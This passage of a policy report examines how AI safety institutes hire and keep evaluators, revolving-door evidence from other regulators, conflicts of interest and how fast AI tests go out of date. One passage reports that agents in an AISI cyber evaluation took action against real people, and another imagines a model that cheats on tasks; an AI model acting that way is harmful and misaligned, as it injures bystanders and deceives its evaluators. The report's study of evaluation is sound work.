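Working conditions may matter even more to researchers. The economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers that let them publish tended to offer lower pay. AISI offers its staff chances to publish, access to unreleased models and five days a year for their own learning. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It had therefore lost one of the cheapest ways to attract scientists who could earn more elsewhere.

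### How long they stay

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish staff turnover, average length of service or where leavers go. Most of the known departures are of senior staff. Besides Leung and Irving, AISI has lost Yarin Gal, whom its careers page lists as a former research director. ABC News reports that CAISI has also had departures, and that the successor to its dismissed director resigned after a few months.

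An institute can also lose experts to its own government. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. The officials may have more influence there, but CAISI would have to replace them or run its tests without them.

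Fixed terms guarantee some turnover. If each of the 100 technical staff left after two years, AISI would have to replace 50 of them every year. Four-year terms, the longest NIST's notice allows without a new competition, would cut that to 25. The Zero Energy cyber range took five months to build, so someone on a two-year contract could finish at most four projects of that length, and fewer after allowing for vetting and training.

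Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a congressional hearing in July that CAISI needed the resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Such short terms suit people who want to serve the public without giving up a career in industry. But an institute also needs a core of permanent staff who remember why a test took its present form and which developers' claims proved unreliable.

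LawAI goes further and wants the US government to prepare for temporary surges of outside experts during a national security crisis. It argues that the most current expertise is usually outside government and that needs will change as new threats appear. The weakness is that many of those experts work for frontier developers. After an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, some of the best-qualified people would work for the company under investigation, and others for its competitors.

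### Careers for people who want to stay technical

In many government departments, the only way to earn more is to manage people. A good test-builder then has to choose between a pay freeze and a job that involves building fewer tests. A senior technical grade lets them earn more while continuing to build tests. The US government already has such a grade for scientific and professional staff. In agencies whose appraisal systems meet federal standards, its maximum salary is $228,000, which is $30,800 more than the General Schedule allows, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

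AISI seems to have a similar arrangement in practice. The 15 appointments on the Civil Service Commission's list were all at the grade or salary of a civil service director, yet at least six had titles such as research engineer, software engineer or data scientist. A government can therefore pay technical staff like senior managers, but the list is not evidence that staff paid this way stay longer, and their contracts would not start to run out until 2027.

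Secondments bring in people who keep their jobs elsewhere. The same list includes 12 lawyers from private firms who joined Britain's competition regulator for five to eight months, and four professors who joined the Foreign Office for two years. None of AISI's 15 appointments was a secondment. An AI developer would gain from having an employee who understands the institute, just as a law firm gains from one who understands the regulator, so an institute could not let secondees evaluate their own employer or its closest rivals.

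A university is often a safer partner if its researchers don't depend on a developer for money or computing. Gal held a post at Oxford while he was AISI's research director. Joint posts like his let academics keep their students and job security while they work on evaluations. But the academics have to divide their time, and a university timetable may not suit a test that has to start the day a model arrives. CAISI has looser links with outsiders. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* describes guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits, and one CAISI team takes research associates through the National Academies.

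Fellowships can increase the supply of evaluators faster than higher pay alone would. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* If a tenth of one cohort joined evaluation bodies, that would add about 12 people, nearly half the size of METR's current technical staff. But developers recruit from the same programmes, and Anthropic runs its own four-month fellowship. A government could improve its chances of hiring evaluators by paying for fellowships inside its institutes and having permanent jobs ready for the best fellows.

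### Certifying evaluators

Certifying individuals would help most when a buyer has no other way to judge competence. Kalkar and colleagues expect independent verification organisations to range from large firms to individual consultants. A developer or regulator can look at a large firm's past work, but may know nothing about a consultant new to the field.

A badly designed certification requirement would make the shortage worse. Most American states came to require new certified public accountants to have 150 hours of college credit, in effect a fifth year of study. The economist John Barrios found that this reduced the number of entrants without noticeably improving their quality. Requiring AI evaluators to have a doctorate or five years' experience could have the same effect, and would exclude many people who have built good tests.

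Practical examinations are more promising. Some security qualifications require candidates to break into an unfamiliar computer network and write a report on how they did it. An AI equivalent could give candidates a model that cheats on some tasks, and ask them to find the cheating and decide how far it undermines the results. No study yet shows that such an examination would predict good work on real evaluations. The examiners would also have to replace the tasks often, because a certificate in testing 2024's chatbots would be weak evidence that someone could investigate a large group of AI agents. Writing new tasks would take up the time of the same scarce experts who are needed for evaluations.

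### Whether AI can do the experts' work

If AI could do more of an evaluator's job, evaluation bodies would need fewer people. Judgement about what is worth studying is the hardest part to hand over, because there is often no correct answer to check against. In *TASTE*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research the way experienced researchers do.

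The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten people with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one of the ten was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this person preferred.

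Scores from other human researchers pointed to the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60% and the worst scored about 41%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be about ten points too high or too low, so Fable 5 did only narrowly better than chance. The other models scored close enough to 50% that chance could explain their results.

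Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the poor results. Some models' judgements changed when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for that comparison.

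The 77% figure overstates the experts' reliability. Before the discussions, and with doubtful cases included, they agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for judgements made with strong confidence after a discussion, but discussion did not help when people were less sure. The test also measures only whether a model agrees with experts, as nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research.

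The human judges and Fable 5 might both do better with more effort. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, though most other models did not improve consistently.

Models also fall short on more ordinary work at an organisation that evaluates AI. According to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

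Evaluators can still use AI to write test software, run experiments or search thousands of transcripts, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI with mixed results. They would need to check its work and make sure that a model did not rate its own developer's systems more leniently than others. If AI let 50 people do the work of 100, AISI could double their salaries without raising its pay bill, but it would then lose twice as large a share of its expertise each time someone left.

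## Whether movement between evaluators and industry helps or harms

Experts who leave an evaluation body may go to work for a company they used to evaluate. Established regulators have the same problem. Of the 55 medical reviewers who judged cancer drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010, 15 later took jobs with drug companies or advised them. People also move from industry into regulation, and economists disagree about whether this "revolving door" makes oversight worse.

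### What the hope of a job might do

The "quid pro quo" theory is that officials go easy on companies they want to work for. If it is right, officials who later join a company will have been more lenient towards it than their colleagues were. The "human capital" theory is that companies prefer to hire people who have shown skill, so the hope of a job makes officials work harder. If that is right, officials who leave for industry will have been tougher or more accurate than those who stay.

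Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, expresses the human capital theory as a model of a credit rating analyst who hopes to join an investment bank. The analyst keeps adding effort until

C′(e) = p′(e) × ΔU

Here e is effort, C′(e) is the burden of a little more effort, p′(e) is how much that effort raises the chance of a job offer, and ΔU is what the analyst would gain from the job. A larger pay gap therefore leads to more effort. Extra effort raises the chance of an offer most when about half of the analysts get one, and much less when almost all or almost none do.

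The human capital argument could be weaker for AI if qualified evaluators are so scarce that developers will hire nearly all of them. Evaluators would then have little need to impress or flatter a future employer.

A third possibility is that people who trained together, have the same friends and move between the same jobs share blind spots, regardless of ambition. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, consider the research on the SEC's departing staff inconclusive and propose a different risk of capture, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes as cultural bias among the heads of the SEC's divisions.

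ProMarket suggests how such a bias could develop. SEC lawyers constantly meet defence lawyers, who tend to dislike investors' class actions, but rarely meet the lawyers who bring them, so they may adopt the defence lawyers' view of these cases. This would affect officials who stay at the SEC for their whole careers as well as those who leave, so comparing the two groups would not reveal it.

### Lawyers and bank regulators

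The best evidence for the human capital theory comes from the SEC's trial lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers looked at the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyer also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

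SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won higher damages, in cases that involved damages, than those who did not. Overall, the two groups' cases were about equally likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The link with tougher enforcement was stronger for lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a typical amount of this work, those who joined a firm in the top quarter won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

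On some measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms appeared more lenient if they had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither tougher nor more lenient than the others.

All of these cases had already reached court, so they exclude any investigation that a lawyer might have dropped as a favour to a company. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog Project on Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this problem in cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found hard to drop, and found none. High damages are also an imperfect measure of good work, because a lawyer can be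 too harsh.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 35,000 online CVs of current and former American bank regulators to compare their job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. Even more people joined the regulators at those times.

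The researchers suggest that people become regulators to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. This "regulatory schooling" could also do harm, because regulators would gain from making the rules more complicated than necessary. An AI evaluator might similarly favour an elaborate audit that only a few specialists could carry out. The bank data cannot show whether regulators made rules needlessly complicated, or whether particular regulators did favours for particular banks.

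### Patent examiners and rating analysts

Patent examiners decide whether inventors get the exclusive right to use their inventions, and law firms argue the inventors' cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million American patent applications to the examiners who judged them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them.

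They were also more likely to grant patents to other firms that might have hired them, with grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code as their later employer. Examiners who left for private practice also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, but examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring heavily.

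These examiners were probably not just rewarding better applications. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field, and the patents that examiners granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents on average. Firms need not have offered jobs in return for patents, since examiners could have avoided annoying firms they might want to join.

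Credit rating analysts sometimes leave for the companies whose debt they rate. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared these analysts' ratings with those from other agencies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but not those of other companies. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

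Kempf (2019) found evidence for both theories in a single group. Her final data covered 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings of complex securities, such as bundles of loans, issued between 2000 and 2009. She measured each analyst's accuracy using the corrections that a separate team at Moody's later made to the ratings. About 27% of the analysts later joined prestigious investment banks.

Banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 78%, or 5.5 percentage points, more likely to get a job at a bank. Kempf also estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in an analyst's chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%, so the hope of a job seems to have encouraged better work. But analysts who had rated a particular bank's securities generously were also more likely to get a job at that bank.

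### Why the studies disagree

Kempf's earlier draft offers a convincing explanation of why studies reach different results. Researchers tend to find favouritism when they look at how someone treated the organisation that later hired them. When they count all moves into industry, whether or not the person had dealt with the new employer, they tend to find that the people who left were tougher or better at their jobs.

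| Study | Who moved | Did it examine decisions affecting the later employer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers to law firms | Mostly no | Tougher on some measures |
| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators to private jobs | No | More departures when enforcement was strict |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners to law firms | Yes | More patents for the later employer |
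| *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* | Rating analysts to companies they rated | Yes | Higher ratings for the later employer |
| Kempf | Rating analysts to investment banks | Yes, along with other decisions | More accurate overall, but kinder to the later employer |

This helps explain the results at the SEC. A law firm that defends companies has no reason to resent a government lawyer who won a large case against another firm's client, and may even want to hire that lawyer. A company is less likely to admire an official who delayed its own product.

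Whether movement helped or harmed overall in Kempf's data also depended on how many employers there were. In the draft, analysts were almost four times as likely to be hired soon by a bank whose products they were not rating as by one whose products they were. Most therefore had more to gain from a general reputation for accuracy than from pleasing one bank.

### A small field with few employers

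An AI evaluator who wants to work on frontier models has only a few possible employers, and may already have tested most of their models. This makes the evaluator's position more like a patent examiner's than an SEC lawyer's. The evidence from patents and bond ratings is therefore more relevant than the evidence from the SEC, and it suggests a fairly small bias towards the companies an evaluator hopes to join. Patent examiners' favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring heavily, as AI developers are now.

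However, patent examiners work with much less supervision than AI evaluators. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". Several people usually work on an AI evaluation, so colleagues can object if one of them softens a finding. This protection is weaker if everyone on the team hopes to work for the same developer.

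Hiring only people with no industry background would rule out much of the available talent. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, a US government report, quotes Anthropic's comment that "red teaming talent currently resides within private AI labs". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The supply of outside evaluators has grown since then, but many of the most experienced still come from developers. The SEC's experience with recruits from private firms offers some reassurance about hiring from industry, though those recruits had usually worked for a company's lawyers rather than for the company itself.

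Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favours. The "monoculture" warning that Kalkar and colleagues repeat comes from Miranda Bogen and her colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. If they are right, a new evaluation body could add staff without adding a new point of view. Embedded evaluators could be especially prone to these blind spots, because they talk to the developer's engineers every day and may never meet anyone its products have harmed.

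METR's criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that people from similar backgrounds can disagree in public. It is weaker evidence against a monoculture, because both organisations already considered automated AI research an important risk. A better test would be whether METR investigated a danger that nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this "ideological capture" by having lawmakers, rather than verifiers, decide which risks need regulation. Evaluation bodies could also let fraud investigators, doctors or teachers choose some of the tests, instead of consulting them after AI researchers have designed everything. These experts would need technical partners, but they would probably ask different questions from AI researchers.

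### The chair of ARIA

In September 2026 a British dispute showed how hard it can be to manage a conflict of interest after someone has taken an industry job. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) since 2022. ARIA does not evaluate AI models, but much of the research it funds involves AI. On 2 September Anthropic announced that Clifford would manage its relations with governments outside North America, and he planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

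According to McDonald (2026), the science minister, officials had known of Clifford's plans for a month, since 31 July, and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic would get no advantage from information he learned at ARIA.

In a letter that the House of Commons published, Chi Onwurah of the Commons science committee called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford decided to resign two days later. He said he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* notes that the safeguards had lasted five days.

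He resigned, but McDonald let him stay until 6 November under stricter terms. These banned any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report every two weeks on its use of the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in these terms and had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's rules. McDonald did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal would not be enough.

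In the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked what criteria officials had used and whether the government would publish their assessment. His questions were reasonable, because ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) relies on judging each case on its facts. Such a policy can deal with unusual situations but gives outsiders little to check a decision against. A simple ban on chairing a public body while working for a company in the industry it funds or evaluates would have settled Clifford's case in July.

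### Recusal, shares and rotation

Recusal works better for someone who has left a company than for someone who still works there. A former OpenAI engineer could join AISI and stay away from OpenAI's models for a year. Recusal is less practical for leaders. If an institute's chief scientist could not discuss OpenAI, the institute would lose its most senior scientific judgement on one of the most important developers. Decisions about other companies could also affect OpenAI, since a harsh report on a rival might help it.

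Owning shares in a former employer creates a more direct conflict. Suppose a new evaluator still owns $3 million of these shares. If a damaging report reduced their value by 5%, the evaluator would lose $150,000, which is more than the starting salary NIST advertised for an evaluator. Disclosing the shares would warn readers but wouldn't remove the incentive, so an evaluation body should require people to sell them before working on evaluations of that company or its competitors.

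Selling shares in a privately owned developer can be difficult, because the company often decides when employees may sell. The sale can also lead to a large tax bill. American government officials can sometimes postpone the tax if they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest, but people who join a non-profit do not have this option. A body that bans shareholding might need to give recruits several months to sell and keep them on other work in the meantime.

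Analysts who rate companies' bonds tend to become more optimistic and less accurate the longer they cover the same company. Rotating AI evaluators between developers could prevent some of this bias from familiarity, but it wouldn't address financial incentives, and each move would introduce evaluators to another possible employer.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period temporarily bars people who leave an overseer from taking certain industry jobs or lobbying former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have one when they move between auditing and industry in either direction.

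The effect of restrictions on former officials depends heavily on which activities they cover. Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, could join the law firm Kirkland & Ellis immediately but could not appear before the SEC on behalf of its clients for a year. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* objects that he could still give the firm valuable advice behind the scenes. A similar rule would do little for AI evaluation, because a developer would usually want a former evaluator's technical knowledge more than their help in meetings with their former employer.

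A British advisory committee has considered how quickly knowledge gained in government loses its value. In *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, about a former official from the Prime Minister's office who was moving to Anthropic, it gave weight to a gap of more than 11 months and a change of government. The committee was more cautious in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, about the former Prime Minister, who had been out of office for 14 months. It thought it would be hard to show that everything he had learned was obsolete, and noted that he would not advise Anthropic on British policy.

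A one-year wait before an AI evaluator's staff could join a developer would probably be enough to protect most private tests. A developer that hired the builder of a test could train its next model to pass that test, but evaluators would have to replace many of their tests within a year anyway. Knowledge of a rival developer's training methods or security weaknesses might stay valuable for longer, so departing staff would still need a lasting duty of confidentiality.

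Kempf prefers a targeted ban, which stops people from joining organisations they have recently rated, because a ban on the whole industry would do more to weaken their incentive to work hard. In finance, the targeted ban would still leave many banks to choose from. An AI evaluator who had recently tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose three of the most likely employers. Evaluation bodies could reduce this problem by applying the ban only to people who had led an evaluation or had a large say in its conclusions.

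Private evaluators may also have trouble enforcing a ban on staff moving to industry. In California, most contracts that stop people from taking another job are unenforceable, so METR, based in Berkeley, probably could not hold its staff to one. It could still keep new recruits from working on their former employers' models, because that only affects the work it gives them.

### Publishing who goes where

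A 2010 American law requires rating agencies to report when an analyst joins a company they helped to rate. According to The New Republic's *Why Credit Rating Agencies Go Easy*, the first reports listed 82 analysts from Moody's, 24 from Fitch and 23 from Standard & Poor's who had made such moves since January 2006. Researchers used these disclosures to show that analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings.

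The same law requires a "look-back" review, in which the agency checks a departing analyst's earlier work for signs of bias. An AI evaluation body could easily do the same. If one of its staff joined Anthropic, a colleague could reread the reports that person had written about Anthropic in the previous year and compare them with the raw results. The prospect of a review might also discourage staff from favouring companies they hope to join.

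AEF-1, a standard that a group of evaluation organisations published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard makes evaluators easier to compare, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator can still pick one that does not follow it. AISI and CAISI could set a useful example by publishing how many of their technical staff leave for each developer. Outsiders might identify individuals because the numbers are so small, but most of these moves soon become public anyway.

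### What limits do to recruitment

The main argument against strict limits is that good candidates will refuse the job. The most direct evidence comes from American states, some of which restrict where officials who regulate electricity and other utilities can work after they leave. In a 2011 article in the journal *Regulation & Governance*, Marc Law and Cheryl Long found that officials in states with these laws had less expertise, served shorter terms and were less likely to move into the private sector. The laws seem to have reduced both movement into industry and expertise. But states that pass them may differ in other ways, so the laws may not explain the whole gap in expertise.

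A looser comparison comes from Wall Street, where reforms in the early 2000s separated investment banks' research from their deal-making. Research summarised by the Cato Institute found that star analysts were more likely to leave research if their industry had brought the bank a lot of deal-making business. Of those who left, 31.1% went to hedge funds and other investment firms, up from 24.1% before the reforms. The reforms changed analysts' work at the bank and did not limit where they could go next, but the findings still suggest that people with good alternatives will leave if a rule makes their job less rewarding.

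Even without new restrictions, bank regulators were finding it harder to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that about 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on movement could make this worse. Tabakovic and Wollmann found clear favouritism, but they also caution that a cooling-off period might deter talented people from becoming patent examiners.

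An evaluation body could reduce this burden by paying people while they wait. If 25 of AISI's technical staff left each year on an average salary of £105,000, six months' pay for all of them would cost about £1.3 million, or 2% of its £66 million budget. The actual cost would be lower, because only those who had led evaluations of their new employer would need to wait. The payments would not replace the shares a developer might have given them in those six months, but they would let people who rely on a salary accept the rule.

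## How evaluators keep up with the technology

An evaluation body can hire and keep good people and still fall behind the technology. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's older test network. By December, two OpenAI models had finished Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test network, in every completed run.

### How fast tests wear out

AISI had tried to stay ahead of the models. It stopped relying on public hacking puzzles and built its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included anyone defending the system, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. One of those networks, The Last Ones, had some of the same faults. After Mythos Preview finished it, AISI admitted it could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices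 After Mythos Test*. AISI built Zero Energy partly to find out. GPT-6 Astra's typical run there took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra cut both by more than half, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Constantin reports.

Evaluators also have trouble predicting how hard a new test should be. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 soon beat the new projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zero Energy took five months to build. In that time, the length of task models could handle would have grown by about half at the first rate and more than doubled at the second.

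FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI paid for, became too easy almost as quickly. In July 2025 its owner, Epoch AI, added a harder level, Tier 4. The contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, spent weeks on small research projects and turned the results into 50 problems. The best model solved about 5% of them, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

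| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Revised |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Revised |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Revised |

Part of the jump from 38% to 83% came from corrections to the test. OpenAI had found more mistakes in FrontierMath than it expected, so Epoch AI checked the problems with AI models and then with mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. With 19 faulty problems, even a perfect model might have scored well below 100% on the old version.

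A high score on an old test still proves that a model can do the tasks in it. But once several models score close to 100%, the test can't show which of them is most dangerous or how much the next one improves on them.

### Knowledge, methods and access

An evaluation body's staff knowledge, its testing methods and the access developers give it can each go out of date separately. A body with excellent staff may still have useless tests, or may have excellent tests but no access to the model.

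Knowing how a developer trained its chatbots in 2024 is a poor guide to models that work alone for days. Until Zero Energy, even AISI's specialists had not seen models in their ranges form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools. An evaluator who didn't expect this behaviour could easily build a test that gave a model no chance to show it.

Evaluation methods often become outdated because models become too capable for them. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In July, AISI and CAISI used it for a joint assessment of a Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to the technology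 company noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may have been harder.

Some tests become outdated faster than others. In Irregular's tests, OpenAI's models improved from 94% to 100% at attacking networks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but only from 51% to 52% at avoiding detection. Irregular therefore needs new network-attack tests much more urgently than new evasion tests.

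A testing environment can also become unsafe. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because real attackers have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its evaluations around the end of September. Several teams had to work on these changes, so AISI lost their time as well as the results the paused tests would have produced.

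Evaluators' access rights become outdated when developers change how they use models. A right to test a model just before its public release is worth less if the developer has already let thousands of copies work inside the company. Practical obstacles can also limit access. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how Epoch's staff had to enter problems into web apps and mark the answers by hand, because GPT-5 Pro and two competitors then had no interface that software could use. Evaluators can also lose access altogether, as AISI did when it went 17 days without new American models.

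### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Civil aviation offers a warning against leaving too much of an overseer's technical work to industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every American airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything, so for decades it has authorised some manufacturers' employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually and deal with them directly, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own. The FAA office that oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this system had fewer than 50 staff.

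The 737 MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner. Its engines were larger and further forward than the old ones, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved part of the tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

According to a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated the checking of 28 of Boeing's 87 certification plans, each covering part of the work needed for approval. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA's engineers had understood that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres, and had paid it little attention.

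In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The software could now act at low speeds, including soon after take-off, and could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change. But Boeing did not send the FAA documents explaining it, and key certification engineers later told the inspector general that they had not known about it. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals, and the officials who agreed did not know how much the software had changed.

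In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not report it to the agency.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The FAA reviewed the software in detail only after this crash. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for similar reasons. The two accidents killed 346 people.

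In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had understood too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Different groups at the FAA had received only fragments of information about the software, so few people could see its full importance. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2020 the House committee blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, however, considered the delegation system basically effective, though it recommended improvements.

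Engineers who had worked on MCAS themselves would have had a better chance of noticing that a minor feature had become dangerous, though more expertise might not have been enough when the company was withholding information from the FAA. The December estimate also shows that an overseer can understand a risk and still fail to act on it.

In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and to examine a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating work on critical features. It also ordered regular training for the FAA's engineers and inspectors. But in February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still retaliate against its employees who acted for the FAA, for instance through their pay.

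The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and FAA inspectors would issue these certificates in alternate weeks.

AI developers also change their systems after outsiders have examined them. An evaluation body therefore needs to know whenever a developer gives a model new tools or lets it act with less supervision, and it needs someone on staff who understands how the parts of the whole system work together. It should also keep running some tests itself, as the FAA's inspectors do in alternate weeks, even if contractors could run them all.

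### Regulators with laboratories

Older regulators have tried to keep their knowledge current by doing research. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), some scientists who review companies' applications for vaccines and other biological products also work in the laboratory. This kind of expertise proved useful in early 2008, when patients had severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner, and some died. Standard purity tests could not detect the problem, but FDA chemists and university researchers identified a contaminant that closely resembled heparin. In March the agency published two methods for finding it, which companies and foreign regulators could use at once.

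But the FDA had never inspected the Chinese factory that supplied the ingredient, because it had confused the factory with another one. Good chemists could not make up for the missed inspection. The year before, members of the FDA's science board had warned that the agency's scientific base had eroded and that it could not keep up with new developments.

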